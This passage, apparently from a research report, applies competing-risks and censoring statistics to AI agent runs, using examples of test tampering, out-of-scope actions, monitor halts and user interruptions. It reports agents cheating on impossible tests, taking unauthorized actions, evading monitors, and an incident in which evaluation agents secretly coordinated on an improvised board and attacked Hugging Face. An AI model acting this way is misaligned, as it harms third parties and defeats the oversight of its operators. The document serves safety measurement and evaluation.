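Predicting what would happen without tampering is harder, because it depends on what the runs that tampered would have done instead. In an invented example, 100 runs can tamper only at step 1 and go out of scope only at step 2. Forty tamper and never reach step 2. Of the other 60, 15 go out of scope and 45 do neither. If the operator had prevented tampering, all 100 runs would have reached step 2.

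| If the 40 runs had been unable to tamper | Extra out-of-scope runs | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None would have gone out of scope | 0 | 15 |
| They would have done so as often as the other 60 | 10 | 25 |
| All would have gone out of scope | 40 | 55 |

The logged hazard at step 2 is 15/60, or 25%, in every row, and all three rows are consistent with the same log.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that this problem is general. He assumed a hidden failure time for every cause, as in the older models. His first theorem derives the observable data from any joint distribution of these times. His second shows that the joint distribution can't be recovered from the data, because some set of independent times would produce exactly the same data even if the real times are dependent. A model that assumes independence can therefore always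 fit, and Tsiatis warned researchers not to take a good fit as confirmation of the assumption.

His example has two causes of death, with

P(T_1 > t_1 and T_2 > t_2) = exp(−0.1·t_1 − 0.2·t_2 − δ·t_1·t_2)

The hidden times are independent if δ is zero. With δ = 0.02, subjects with a late time for one cause tend to have an early time for the other. If cause 1 were the only cause, the chance of surviving to time 10 would be exp(−1), or 37%. An analyst who had perfect data but assumed independence would calculate exp(−2), or 14%.

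### The dispute over hidden times

Three years later, Prentice and colleagues abandoned hidden times, partly because of non-identifiability. They also objected that the models rested on unwarranted assumptions and that hidden times had no clear physical meaning. They proposed studying how event types are related by using signs of one risk as time-varying covariates in the hazard model for another. For example, an analyst could record when an agent first opens its test files and check whether its out-of-scope hazard is higher afterward. A higher hazard would suggest that the same runs are prone to both events, but it wouldn't predict the effect of making the tests read-only.

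Lindqvist agrees that assumptions about hidden times are untestable but thinks engineers can have good reasons to make them. If a maintenance crew replaces a part before it breaks, the planner still needs to know when it would have broken. The crew probably replaced parts that looked worn, so it is a poor assumption that replacement and failure times are independent, but knowledge of how the crew works may support a better one.

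Covariates can also overturn the non-identifiability result, under conditions given in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989). These conditions are for proportional hazards and accelerated failure time models, so the analyst still has to assume that covariates act on the hidden times in one of those ways.

An operator can study what an agent would have done without tampering more directly than a doctor can study the equivalent question in a patient, by restoring the run to the step before it tampered, locking the tests, and letting several copies continue. The copies will probably end differently from one another, which favors the view of Prentice and colleagues, because there is then no single hidden step at which the run would have gone out of scope. The copies still give a probability of going out of scope, which is what the operator wants.

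That probability applies only to locking the tests at that moment. If the tests are read-only from the start, an agent may discover this at step 5 and plan the rest of its run differently.

### Making the tests read-only

Suppose that read-only tests make tampering impossible in the invented batch. If the other hazards stay the same, more runs survive each block and can go out of scope later:

F_A = 1 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.495 × 0.05 = 0.075

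The risk of an out-of-scope action rises from 6.9% to 7.5%. But an agent that can't edit a test may look for another way to make it pass, such as using a stray password to change the test server. Suppose half of the tampering hazard moves to out-of-scope actions and the other half disappears. The out-of-scope hazards become 4.5%, 7% and 7.5%, and

F_A = 1 × 0.045 + 0.725 × 0.07 + 0.457 × 0.075 = 0.130

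The table adds two more extreme cases.

| Where the tampering hazard goes | Out-of-scope action | Harmless end | Still going at the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to harmless ends | 6.9% | 72.1% | 21.0% |
| Nowhere: the other hazards stay the same | 7.5% | 65.3% | 27.2% |
| Half to out-of-scope actions | 13.0% | 63.0% | 24.0% |
| All to out-of-scope actions | 18.2% | 60.8% | 21.0% |

The original log is compatible with every row. All its runs had editable tests, so it contains no example of an agent that would have edited a test but couldn't.

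Whether the change is worth making could depend on which row is correct. Before the change, 18.2% of runs ended in tampering or an out-of-scope action, and the share is lower in both of the middle rows. But suppose an out-of-scope action does ten times as much damage as tampering. Read-only tests then reduce expected damage by 7% if the other hazards stay the same, but increase it by 62% if half of the tampering hazard moves to out-of-scope actions. Expected damage starts to rise above its original level once about 5% of the tampering hazard moves.

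### Experiments, bounds and assumed dependence

The most direct way to find out is to give a random half of new runs read-only tests and change nothing else. If the operator also rewrites the prompt, the experiment measures the combined effect of both changes.

The analyst should compare hazards as well as cumulative incidences. Block 1 gives the cleanest comparison because every run is still at risk. Among 1,000 runs with read-only tests, we expect about 20 out-of-scope actions in block 1 if their hazard stays at 2%, and about 45 if half of the tampering hazard moves to them. In later blocks, the two groups may contain different mixes of easy and hard tasks, because the change affects which runs are still going.

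Without an experiment, the analyst can calculate bounds. Lindqvist describes a result by Peterson for the probability G_A(t) that event A would happen by time t if no other event could:

F_A(t) ≤ G_A(t) ≤ F(t)

Here F(t) is the probability of any event. For the invented batch, the bounds are 6.9% and 79%, which are too far apart to be useful. They also don't measure what the operator wants to know, because the upper bound assumes that agents never finish their tasks.

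The same reasoning gives narrower bounds if the operator prevents only tampering. If the change affects only runs that would have tampered first, the 6.9% that went out of scope would still do so. At most, all of the 11.3% that tampered would also go out of scope, for a total of 18.2%. The true figure could be outside this range if read-only tests also affect other runs, for example if agents infer from the restriction that the operator is strict and become more careful throughout.

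Bedford and Meilijson note in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* that Peterson's bounds are exact at any one time, but that some curves within them are impossible. In the invented batch, the narrower bounds are 2% to 7% for block 1 alone and 6.9% to 18.2% for all three blocks. A curve that reaches 7% after block 1 and 7.5% after block 3 fits both ranges but can't occur. Runs that went out of scope but would otherwise have tampered would have to add 5 percentage points by the end of block 1 and only 0.6 by the end of block 3, and their contribution can't shrink because a run can't undo going out of scope.

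Assuming that event types are independent can underestimate or overestimate how often one would occur if another were removed. In an example that Lindqvist adapts from Bedford and Meilijson, two event types have constant observed hazards, and the first would also have a constant hazard if the second were removed. If the observed rates were 0.01 per minute for out-of-scope actions and 0.03 for tampering, removing tampering could leave an out-of-scope rate anywhere from 0.01 to just under 0.04. Assuming independence gives 0.01, the most optimistic value. In Tsiatis's example, where the observed hazards rise over time, the same assumption is too pessimistic.

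A copula is a function that combines the separate distributions of several variables into a joint distribution. It lets the analyst choose a degree of dependence and see how that choice affects the results. Lindqvist cites a proof by Zheng and Klein that if the copula for the hidden times is known, the data determine the separate distributions.

The Plackett copula, a simple family, describes dependence with an odds ratio. In the example with 100 runs, 15 of the 60 that didn't tamper went out of scope and 45 didn't, so the odds are 1/3. An odds ratio of 3 would make the odds 1 among the 40 that tampered, so 20 of them would have gone out of scope, for a total of 35.

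| Assumed odds ratio | Would-be tamperers who go out of scope | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4 | 19 |
| 1 (independence) | 10 | 25 |
| 3 | 20 | 35 |
| 9 | 30 | 45 |

The analyst can't tell from the data which odds ratio is right, so they should report results for a plausible range. The copula also assumes that preventing tampering leaves the hidden times unchanged, and an agent that replans around a locked file breaks that assumption.

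### What agents do when they gain or lose an option

Experiments have shown that a new option can greatly change an agent's behavior. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made 349 real software problems impossible by adding tests that contradicted existing ones. They told agents to follow the specification and stop if the tests were flawed. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it was given the option to flag a task for a person.

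Submitting a flag ended the run immediately. Having the option to flag lowered the cheating rate of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12% but had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so the effect on one model is a poor guide to the effect on another.

Either flags that ended runs early or a lower cheating hazard could account for all of GPT-5's improvement. Suppose its hazards were constant over the 50 turns the benchmark allowed. Cheating in 54% of runs then corresponds to a hazard of about 1.5% per turn. If that hazard stayed the same and the agent had a 16% chance of flagging at each turn, 9% of runs would end in cheating and 91% in a flag. Cheating would also fall to 9% if the agent never used the flag and its cheating hazard dropped to 0.19% per turn.

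The number of flags would rule out one or both of these extremes, but Bouke notes that the benchmark didn't record flagging as a separate outcome. If both explanations are partly true, an analyst would also need the turn at which each run cheated or flagged to separate their effects.

The new option also came with an instruction to use it, and instructions alone can have a large effect. On a set of simpler programming problems, rewording the prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%.

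Zhong and colleagues also tried making the tests read-only, which prevented agents from editing them but not from cheating in other ways, such as writing code that recognizes a particular test and returns the expected answer. The restriction worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, so read-only tests would not stop all of their tampering.

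The published rates don't show whether individual agents switched methods when they couldn't edit the tests. The benchmark also didn't measure out-of-scope actions, so it can't show how much of the tampering hazard would shift to those actions.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models for unauthorized actions in six simulated workplace scenarios, such as sorting email and managing a software release. They varied whether the agent's context still contained the limits on its authority and whether the environment offered a working tool for an unauthorized action. Every task had an authorized solution. They counted a loss of control only if an unauthorized action took effect.

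| Limits still in context? | Unauthorized tool available? | Loss of control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% | 0% to 1.3% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.3% | 6.5% to 13.2% |
| No | No | 0% | 0% to 1.3% |
| No | Yes | 55.0% | 49.3% to 60.5% |

Each row covers 300 runs. Ying and colleagues conclude that neither missing limits nor an available tool is enough alone to cause substantial loss of control. But the two zeros follow from the design, because an unauthorized action can't take effect if no tool allows it, so they don't show whether agents would have tried.

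The comparison between 9.3% and 55.0% is more informative because the same tools were available in both cases, so the difference comes from what the agents knew about their limits. The experiment also varied time pressure and similar demands. When the tool was available but the limits were missing, greater pressure raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, although one of the five models did slightly better.

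The experiment doesn't measure substitution between event types. The researchers supplied the unauthorized tools, so an agent that lost access to one couldn't improvise another route as it might on a real computer. They also reported one rate per condition at a fixed turn limit, which doesn't show how the hazard changed during a run.

How strongly agents respond also depends on the model and the task. In ten other scenarios with high pressure, missing limits and an available tool, the rate ranged from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for minimax-m2.7. It ranged by scenario from 20% for granting access rights to 100% for reversing a software release.

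### Runs that fail together

The intervals in the table assume that the 300 runs are independent. But each row has ten runs for every combination of model and scenario, and runs of the same combination often end alike. In 6 of the 30 combinations, none of the 40 runs across all conditions led to a loss of control.

The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the runs in a group are, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for runs that always end the same way. With m runs in each group, n runs carry about as much information as

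n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent runs. If the second invented batch had ten runs for each of 100 tasks and a correlation of 0.3, its 1,000 runs would carry the information of 1,000/3.7, or about 270. The 95% interval for the risk of an out-of-scope action would widen from between 5.2% and 8.6% to between about 3.6% and 10.2%. Applying the same assumed correlation to Ying and colleagues' 55.0% would stretch its interval to between about 44% and 66%.

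A correlation of 0.3 is a substantial dependence. If one run of a task goes out of scope, the chance that another run of the same task does so rises from 6.9% to

0.069 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.069) = 0.35

Adding tasks helps much more than adding runs of each task. Two runs of each of 500 tasks would give 1,000 runs, with as much information as about 770 independent runs. With only 100 tasks, however many times each was repeated, the runs could not give more information than 100/0.3, or about 333, independent runs. In an experiment with read-only tests, the operator can reduce the problem by running every task with and without them and comparing the results within each task.

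Adding tasks doesn't remove the dependence between runs that comes from using the same model. If the model has learned a harmful behavior, that behavior can affect every run. An analyst with logs from only that model can't tell how much of the risk would disappear with a different model.

Dependence also changes the forecast for several agents working at once. Suppose ten agents each have a 6.9% risk of going out of scope. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

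1 − (1 − 0.069)^10 = 0.51

The chance that at least one of the ten goes out of scope is 6.9% if all ten always end the same way, and 69% if no two ever go out of scope together. Bouke gives the general form of these limits and points out that agents that cannot communicate can still be dependent, because they may share a model, a task or an environment.

The expected number of out-of-scope agents is 0.69 in all three cases, so when incidents are rarer, each involves more agents on average. A lower chance of an incident therefore isn't necessarily an improvement. With a correlation of 0.3, the beta-binomial, a standard model in which risk varies between tasks, gives a 26% chance of at least one out-of-scope agent. When there is at least one, the average number is 2.6, compared with 1.4 under independence.

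These calculations assume each agent's risk stays at 6.9%. If agents can communicate, one agent's discovery may raise the others' risk, and the chance that at least one goes out of scope could then exceed 69%.

### The Hugging Face incident

Communication had this kind of effect in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident, based on an investigation by staff from METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

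If at least 20,000 agents were running, no more than 3.5% of them took part in the attack. If each agent had joined independently with a probability of 3.5%, we would expect about 19 participants in a group of 533. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined.

Those 533 weren't a random sample. Agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat, often because their task was impossible. The high participation could therefore reflect shared difficulty as well as communication.

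The timing suggests that communication between agents helped the attack spread. Agents had faced impossible tasks since July 8, but hundreds switched to the attack on July 11, soon after one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another reproduced the method and posted it on the board. New groups of agents launched on July 10 and 11 also added to the numbers.

In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages between agents. OpenAI also reports that some models had learned during training to work together through improvised channels, and that the training had rewarded this behavior. Many agents therefore started the evaluation with the same tendency to look for such a channel, so their behavior was already dependent before the evaluation began.

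Agents also affected how other agents' runs ended. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks in order to gather information for the group. Recruiter agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to run these experiments. If a hazard model were fitted to isolated agents, its data would not include this behavior.

Difficult tasks also played a part, as Bouke's ratio of 47 between never-solved and solved tasks indicates. If agents discussed 100 tasks on the board, for example, that would be 93 of the 198 never-solved tasks and 7 of the other 700:

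(93/198) / (7/700) = 47

The ratio is the same for any number of discussed tasks. It shows that task difficulty and use of the board were closely linked, but it doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of communication, because one agent with an unsolved task could have drawn in other agents.

Data from 1,200 connected agents provide very little information about how often such incidents happen. If the correlation among all of them were 0.3, they would count as about three independent runs. An analyst estimating the rate of attacks by connected groups would have to treat the whole group as one unit and would have only one event.

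The rate would also apply only under similar conditions. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and instructions used in its coding product.

Bouke warns against assuming that ten agents sharing their findings are equivalent to one agent with ten times the budget. In the invented data, if hazards were constant, one agent with 30 blocks of steps would have an 8.6% risk of going out of scope, because its first event of any type ends the run. Ten independent agents with three blocks each would have about a 50% chance that at least one goes out of scope.

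Bouke proposes testing whether groups of agents that share findings take more out-of-scope actions than groups that have the same total budget but don't share findings. The test would need many separate groups of each kind working on the same tasks, because adding agents to one connected group adds little independent information.

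## Runs cut short by monitors, people and budgets

The estimate that 6.9% of runs in the second invented batch go out of scope is based on the assumption that the 160 early dropouts were unrelated to the agents' behavior. If a monitor instead halted those runs because they looked suspicious, the counts in the log would be the same, but 6.9% would probably be wrong. The right figure would then depend on whether the operator plans to keep the monitor.

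### What independent censoring requires

Let T be the step at which a run would have its first event if nothing cut it short, and let C be the last step at which anyone would be watching it. Censoring is independent if, for every step t and every event type k,

P(T = t and the event is of type k, given T ≥ t, C ≥ t and x) = P(T = t and the event is of type k, given T ≥ t and x)

Here x is whatever part of the run's earlier record the analyst takes into account. The left side is the hazard among runs still under observation, which the analyst can estimate. The right side is the hazard among all runs that would still be event-free at step t, including those no longer observed.

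Whether the equation holds can depend on what x includes. Suppose a monitor is more likely to halt runs with more errors, but halts at random among runs with the same number. The censoring is then independent if the analyst compares only runs with the same number of errors, but informative if the analyst ignores errors, because the halted runs had more errors on average than the rest.

The analyst can't confirm the assumption from the log, since nobody saw what the runs that were cut short would have done next. The analyst has to judge it by how each record ended.

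### How a run's record can end

When a monitor, a person or a budget limit stops a run, the stop is a competing event if the operator wants to forecast a situation where such stops can still happen, and censoring if the operator wants to know what would have happened without them.

| How the record ends | Usual treatment | Likely to be informative? |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst exports the log while the run is going | Censoring | Rarely, unless an incident prompted the export |
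| The run reaches a fixed budget | Censoring | No, if the budget and the clock use the same unit |
| The software crashes | Censoring | Sometimes, because agents can cause crashes |
| A user interrupts | Competing event if users will keep interrupting, otherwise censoring | Usually |
| A monitor halts the run | Competing event if the monitor stays, otherwise censoring | Almost always |
| The agent stops by itself | Competing event | The question rarely arises, because the stop is itself an outcome |

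Of the ways a record can be cut short, the export date is the least likely to mislead. A run that started an hour before the export and was still going has a short record only because it started late. The cutoff could still mislead if the operator had just switched to a riskier model, because short records would then come mostly from the new model.

Even a budget fixed in advance can make censoring informative if it is set in tokens but time is measured in steps. With a limit of one million tokens, an agent that writes 5,000 tokens per step gets 200 steps, while a struggling agent that writes 10,000 gets only 100. The runs still under observation at step 150 are then mostly the ones that were going well. Measuring time in tokens solves this because every run then has the same limit.

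Crashes also need a check for whether the agent caused them. A power failure has nothing to do with the agent, but an agent that starts hundreds of processes can crash its own machine, and it may have been about to do something else unusual.

### Four answers from one log

If the monitor stays, its halts are a competing event, and they leave fewer runs to go out of scope later. After block 1, 600 of the 1,000 invented runs were still going, and 300 were still going after block 2, so

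F_A = 1 × 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.059

Dividing the 59 logged out-of-scope actions by the 1,000 runs gives 5.9%. This method gives too low a figure when runs drop out for unrelated reasons, but the figure is correct here as long as the monitor stays in place.

If the operator plans to remove the monitor, the analyst has to estimate what the halted runs would have done. If they were typical, the 100 halted after block 1 would have had a 4% out-of-scope hazard in block 2, and 60% of them would have been event-free after it. All halted runs still going in block 3 would have had a hazard of 5%. The extra out-of-scope actions are

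100 × 0.04 + 100 × 0.60 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.05 = 4 + 3 + 3 = 10

Adding these to the 59 gives 69, or 6.9%.

But the monitor chose these runs because they looked dangerous. Suppose their out-of-scope hazard was five times that of the runs still observed, with the other hazards unchanged. It would then be 20% in block 2 and 25% in block 3. In block 2, 20% of the 100 would go out of scope, 6% would tamper with their tests and 30% would end harmlessly, leaving 44% to enter block 3:

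100 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.44 × 0.25 + 60 × 0.25 = 20 + 11 + 15 = 46

The total is 105 runs, or 10.5%.

An analyst who assumes nothing about the hazards of the halted runs can only give bounds on the share of runs that would have gone out of scope. The share is 5.9% if none of the 160 halted runs would have done so, and (59 + 160)/1,000, or 21.9%, if all of them would have. Reviewers may be able to narrow this range. If they established that 90 of the halted runs could not have left their permitted area, the upper bound would fall to 12.9%.

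A sensitivity analysis shows how the answer changes between the bounds. Here the analyst varies how many times higher the out-of-scope hazard was in the halted runs:

| Hazard of halted runs, relative to observed runs | Out-of-scope incidence without the monitor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% |
| 1 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 7.9% |
| 3 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 10.5% |
| 10 | 14.1% |

An operator who will tolerate 8% can remove the monitor only if the hazard of the halted runs was no more than about twice the average. Whether it was that low is a more useful question than whether censoring was independent, because people who have read the halted transcripts may have a view on it.

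All of these figures assume that the monitor affects runs only by ending them. If agents behave more carefully because they know about it, removing it could also raise the hazard in the 840 runs it never halted, and 21.9% would not be an upper bound.

### Weighting the runs that remain

An analyst who knows what the monitor reacted to can use the runs it didn't halt to represent similar runs that it halted. This method, inverse probability of censoring weighting, weights each run still under observation by one divided by its probability of having stayed under observation that long. If half of the runs of a certain kind were halted, each remaining run of that kind counts twice.

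The method comes from the statistician James Robins. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), he treated censoring as one more treatment given over time, and estimated outcomes under the rule "never censored". What agents would do without the monitor is a causal question of the same kind.

For a small example, take the 700 invented runs that were event-free after block 1, and suppose the monitor reacted to errors.

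| Errors in block 1 | Event-free | Halted | Still observed | Weight | Out-of-scope actions in block 2 | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 240 | 90 | 150 | 240/150 = 1.60 | 12 | 19.2 |
| Fewer than three | 460 | 10 | 450 | 460/450 = 1.02 | 12 | 12.3 |

The weighted hazard in block 2 is 31.5/700, or 4.5%, instead of 4%. After block 2, the monitor halted 20 of the 100 event-free runs with more errors and 40 of the 260 others. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of staying under observation, so the weights in block 3 are

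1/(0.625 × 0.80) = 2.00 and 1/(0.978 × 0.846) = 1.21

The 8 and 7 out-of-scope actions in block 3 then count as 24.5. Together with the 20 from block 1, this gives 76 per 1,000, or 7.6%.

The weights correct only for errors. If the monitor also read the agents' reasoning and halted runs that mentioned a stray password, 7.6% is still too low. The weights must account for every logged fact that influenced both the halts and what the runs would have done next. An operator who runs the monitor is better placed to do this than a hospital, because the operator can store the exact score the monitor acted on.

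The record used in the weights also has to be updated during the run. *Nonparametric Efficient Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Competing Risks* (2026) multiplies probabilities in the same way, calculating each one from the patient's history up to that point. It credits Robins and Finkelstein with showing in 2000 that such weights can correct this kind of selection.

Weighting also requires that every kind of run had some chance of continuing, a condition statisticians call positivity. Many monitors violate it. If a monitor halts every run with a suspicion score above 0.9, no run above 0.9 remains to represent the halted ones, and the weight would be one divided by zero. If only a few such runs continue, the estimate depends heavily on each of them. For example, if 2 of 50 highly suspicious runs continue, each has a weight of 25, and an out-of-scope action in one of them adds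 2.5 percentage points to the estimate for 1,000 runs.

Even with the right weights, the result depends on how the analyst uses them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) show this for data with a single event type in *Weighting Scheme and Construction in IPCW Survival Estimation*, where they compare six estimators of event-free survival. The calculation above follows the design they recommend, which weights both the events and the runs at risk and updates the weights over time. In their simulations, this design was more stable than the alternatives when events were few or censoring was heavy. Averaging the weighted runs separately at each time can produce a survival curve that rises or exceeds 100%.

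Two of the six estimators fail under a fixed budget because they estimate how many runs are event-free now by adding up the weighted events that come later, and events that would have come after the budget can't be observed. In the invented batch with typical dropouts, the simpler of the two would put event-free survival after block 1 at 49% instead of 70%, because it omits the 21% of runs that outlast the budget. Chen and colleagues also found that the choice of estimator meaningfully changed survival curves from a study of women with HIV.

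### Letting some halted runs continue

A more direct remedy is to find out what halted runs would have done. When the monitor raises an alarm, the operator halts the real run, copies its state into a replica of the environment where the copy can do no harm, and lets a random sample of these copies continue.

Suppose the operator does this for 25 of the 100 invented runs halted after block 1 and 15 of the 60 halted after block 2. If 7 and 3 of them go out of scope within the budget, each stands for four halted runs, so the estimate is

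(59 + 4 × 7 + 4 × 3)/1,000 = 0.099

If the runs are independent, the 95% interval is roughly 7% to 13%. This is much narrower than the bounds of 5.9% to 21.9%, and it required only 40 copies. The 9.9% estimate can also be used in the sensitivity analysis, where it corresponds to a hazard about 4.3 times the average.

The operator must choose at random which halted runs to continue, because continuing only those that look least alarming would bring back the original bias. The replica also has to be convincing, since an agent that notices a missing server or a reset clock may behave differently. A convincing replica is hardest to build for the runs that matter most, such as those where an agent is about to enter a stranger's system, which the operator can't copy. For those runs, the operator may have to use bounds instead.

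### Maintenance crews that see a failure coming

Halted runs are like worn parts that a maintenance crew replaces before they break. Treating either the halts or the replacements as independent censoring, meaning unrelated to the risk of failure, makes failure look less likely than it is.

Cooke proposed an alternative called random-signs censoring. Lindqvist and Langseth (2004), in *Statistical Modelling and Inference for Component Failure Times Under Preventive Maintenance*, write X for the time a part would fail and Z for the time the crew would service it. Under random-signs censoring, whether service comes first (Z < X) is independent of X. The idea is that a part gives some warning before it fails, and the crew is equally likely to notice the warning whatever the part's age.

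Suppose 50 of 100 parts would fail in their first year and 50 in their second, and the crew catches 40% of each group shortly before failure. The log then shows 30 failures and 20 services in each year. An analyst who treated services as independent censoring at the end of the year would put the risk of failure in the first year at 30/100, or 30%. Under random signs, the parts that failed have the same distribution of failure times as all parts:

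P(X ≤ t) = P(X ≤ t, given X < Z)

This gives 30/60, or 50%, which is correct.

The repair-alert model adds an assumption about when the crew acts. If a part would fail at time x and the crew services it first, the probability that the service comes by time z is

P(Z ≤ z, given Z < X and X = x) = G(z)/G(x)

The increasing function G describes how alert the crew is over time. A simple choice is G(t) = t^β, for which the average service time is β/(β + 1) times the average failure time. With β = 1, the crew acts on average halfway to failure, and with β = 9, it acts 90% of the way there. A good monitor would have a high β, because it would let runs do as much useful work as possible before halting them.

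Assuming that removals are independent of failures can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Lindqvist, Langseth and Støve (2003), in *Modeling of Dependence Between Critical Failure and Preventive Maintenance*, analyzed 218 confirmed failures of aircraft radios and 107 cases in which crews removed a radio that worked when tested. They estimated 4.35 failures per 1,000 units of time with the repair-alert model and 3.09 assuming independence. A statistical test did not reject independence (p ≈ 0.15), even though the lower figure might be wrong. Both figures leave out 44 radios that were still working when observation ended at time 630. Counting their time in service would lower the independence figure to about 2.2.

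The data can sometimes rule out the random signs model. The model implies that, at any time, the share of all services that have already happened is larger than the share of all failures that have. Lindqvist and Langseth plot the two shares and find this pattern for the radios and for a mechanical component. Other kinds of dependence can produce the same pattern, so finding it doesn't prove the model.

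Monitors halt runs before they go out of scope, much as maintenance crews replace parts before they fail, but the random signs model of maintenance needs changes before anyone applies it to agents. Every part eventually fails, whereas most runs would never go out of scope, so some of a monitor's halts are false alarms. The model can help estimate when the dangerous runs would have gone out of scope, but not how many of the halted runs were dangerous. Researchers can estimate that number by letting a sample of halted runs continue in a replica of their environment.

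The assumption of a constant chance of detection is also doubtful. An agent that goes out of scope at step 5 gives a monitor little to react to, and an agent that has learned which signs trigger a halt may avoid showing them. In the invented batch, the monitor halted runs only at the ends of blocks 1 and 2, so it could not have prevented an out-of-scope action in block 1.

Halted runs may also resume. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) discusses maintenance models for systems that keep operating after a repair. These models are closer to a coding session in which the user interrupts the agent, corrects it and tells it to continue.

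### How often people interrupt agents

Published data on interruptions come mostly from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports interruptions per turn for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

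If these rates were the same at every turn, 40% of ten-turn sessions would have at least one interruption at the lower rate and 61% at the higher. An analyst who ended every record at the first interruption would lose much of the data from long sessions.

Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that many interruptions are informative. In a sample of 500,000, which Claude itself classified, users supplied missing context or corrections in 32%, and interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%. Those runs were probably going worse than average. But 7% of interruptions came from users who had received enough help to continue alone, and another 7% from users who wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing the code. Many of those runs were probably about to end harmlessly. Treating every interruption as the same kind of censoring mixes opposite biases, so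 it helps to record the reason for each one.

A user's experience also affects how they supervise an agent. Newer users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic suggests that newer users have less need to interrupt because they approve each action, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks. An analyst who weights for interruptions should therefore include the user's experience, the approval setting and the difficulty of the task.

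Interruption rates are similar in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent data set of almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of prompts, they let the agent finish and then objected. These objections count as events during a session, but they don't cut it short.

The two sources differ on how often the agent stops to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asks questions in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising and don't explain it. The users and definitions may differ between the studies, so an operator would do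 better to measure these rates in its own logs than to rely on either study's figures.

Some sessions never reach a data set. Baumann and colleagues rated the success of the sessions they captured at 73.2 out of 100 on average, then asked how much that average would change if users had abandoned other sessions that were never recorded. If 10% of all sessions were missing and each scored zero, the average would be 0.9 × 73.2, or 65.9. With 30% missing, it would be 51.2. Reweighting the captured sessions cannot correct for this unless the operator at least knows how many runs started.

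A lack of interruptions isn't good evidence of safety. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. The test covered approvals, not interruptions of an agent at work, but it suggests that users let many harmful actions through.

Interruption rates can also change when the product changes. Anthropic's figures date from late 2025 and early 2026, when users had to approve each action unless they changed the setting. From August 14, 2026, new sessions on most plans start in auto mode, where software screens actions instead. If newer users rarely interrupted because they were approving every action, they may now interrupt more often, and weights estimated from the older sessions would be wrong.

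### Budgets that the agent knows about

Censoring runs at a fixed budget does not bias estimates up to that budget, but those estimates may not apply to a different budget if the agent knows how much time it has left.

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, every run stopped at step 20, and the agents saw the number of the current step. Among agents that claimed their reward in the first few steps, 43% gave impulse or craving as the reason. Among those that claimed it in the last few, 16% gave that reason and 42% weighed costs against benefits. The change could come from how long the agents had waited or from how little time remained. No analysis of these data can separate the two effects, because steps taken and steps remaining always add up to 20.

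An experiment could separate them by varying the budget. Bouke proposes running agents with several budgets, telling some agents their budget and hiding it from the others. The analyst would then fit a curve to the results from some of the budgets and use it to predict the out-of-scope incidence at a budget left out, which is a much harder test than fitting a curve to all of them.

Agents that can't see their budgets can't react to them, so runs with two blocks and runs with three should look the same until the end of block 2. In the invented batch, both groups should have an out-of-scope incidence of about 4.8% by then. A clear gap would suggest that the agents had found out their budgets, perhaps from a settings file.

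With disclosed budgets, agents that have only two blocks might take more risks as the limit approaches. If this raised their out-of-scope hazard in block 2 from 4% to 6%, the incidence would be

0.02 + 0.70 × 0.06 = 0.062

An operator who tolerates a risk of up to 5% and reads 4.8% off the three-block curve would approve a budget whose actual risk is 6.2%. The curve could also overstate the risk, if agents with little time left concentrated on the task or handed it over sooner.

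The experiment would need about 4,200 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between 4.8% and 6.2%, and more if runs of the same task tend to end alike. Larger differences between budgets would make the effect easier to detect.

Operators should also run the experiment the way they deploy the agent. Stating the budget once at the start may have less effect than a countdown at every step, and an estimate from runs with hidden budgets doesn't carry over to a product that shows the agent its budget. Published evaluations offer little help, since only five of those in Bouke's audit clearly tell the agent its budget and only three clearly hide it.

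## Testing a forecast before relying on it

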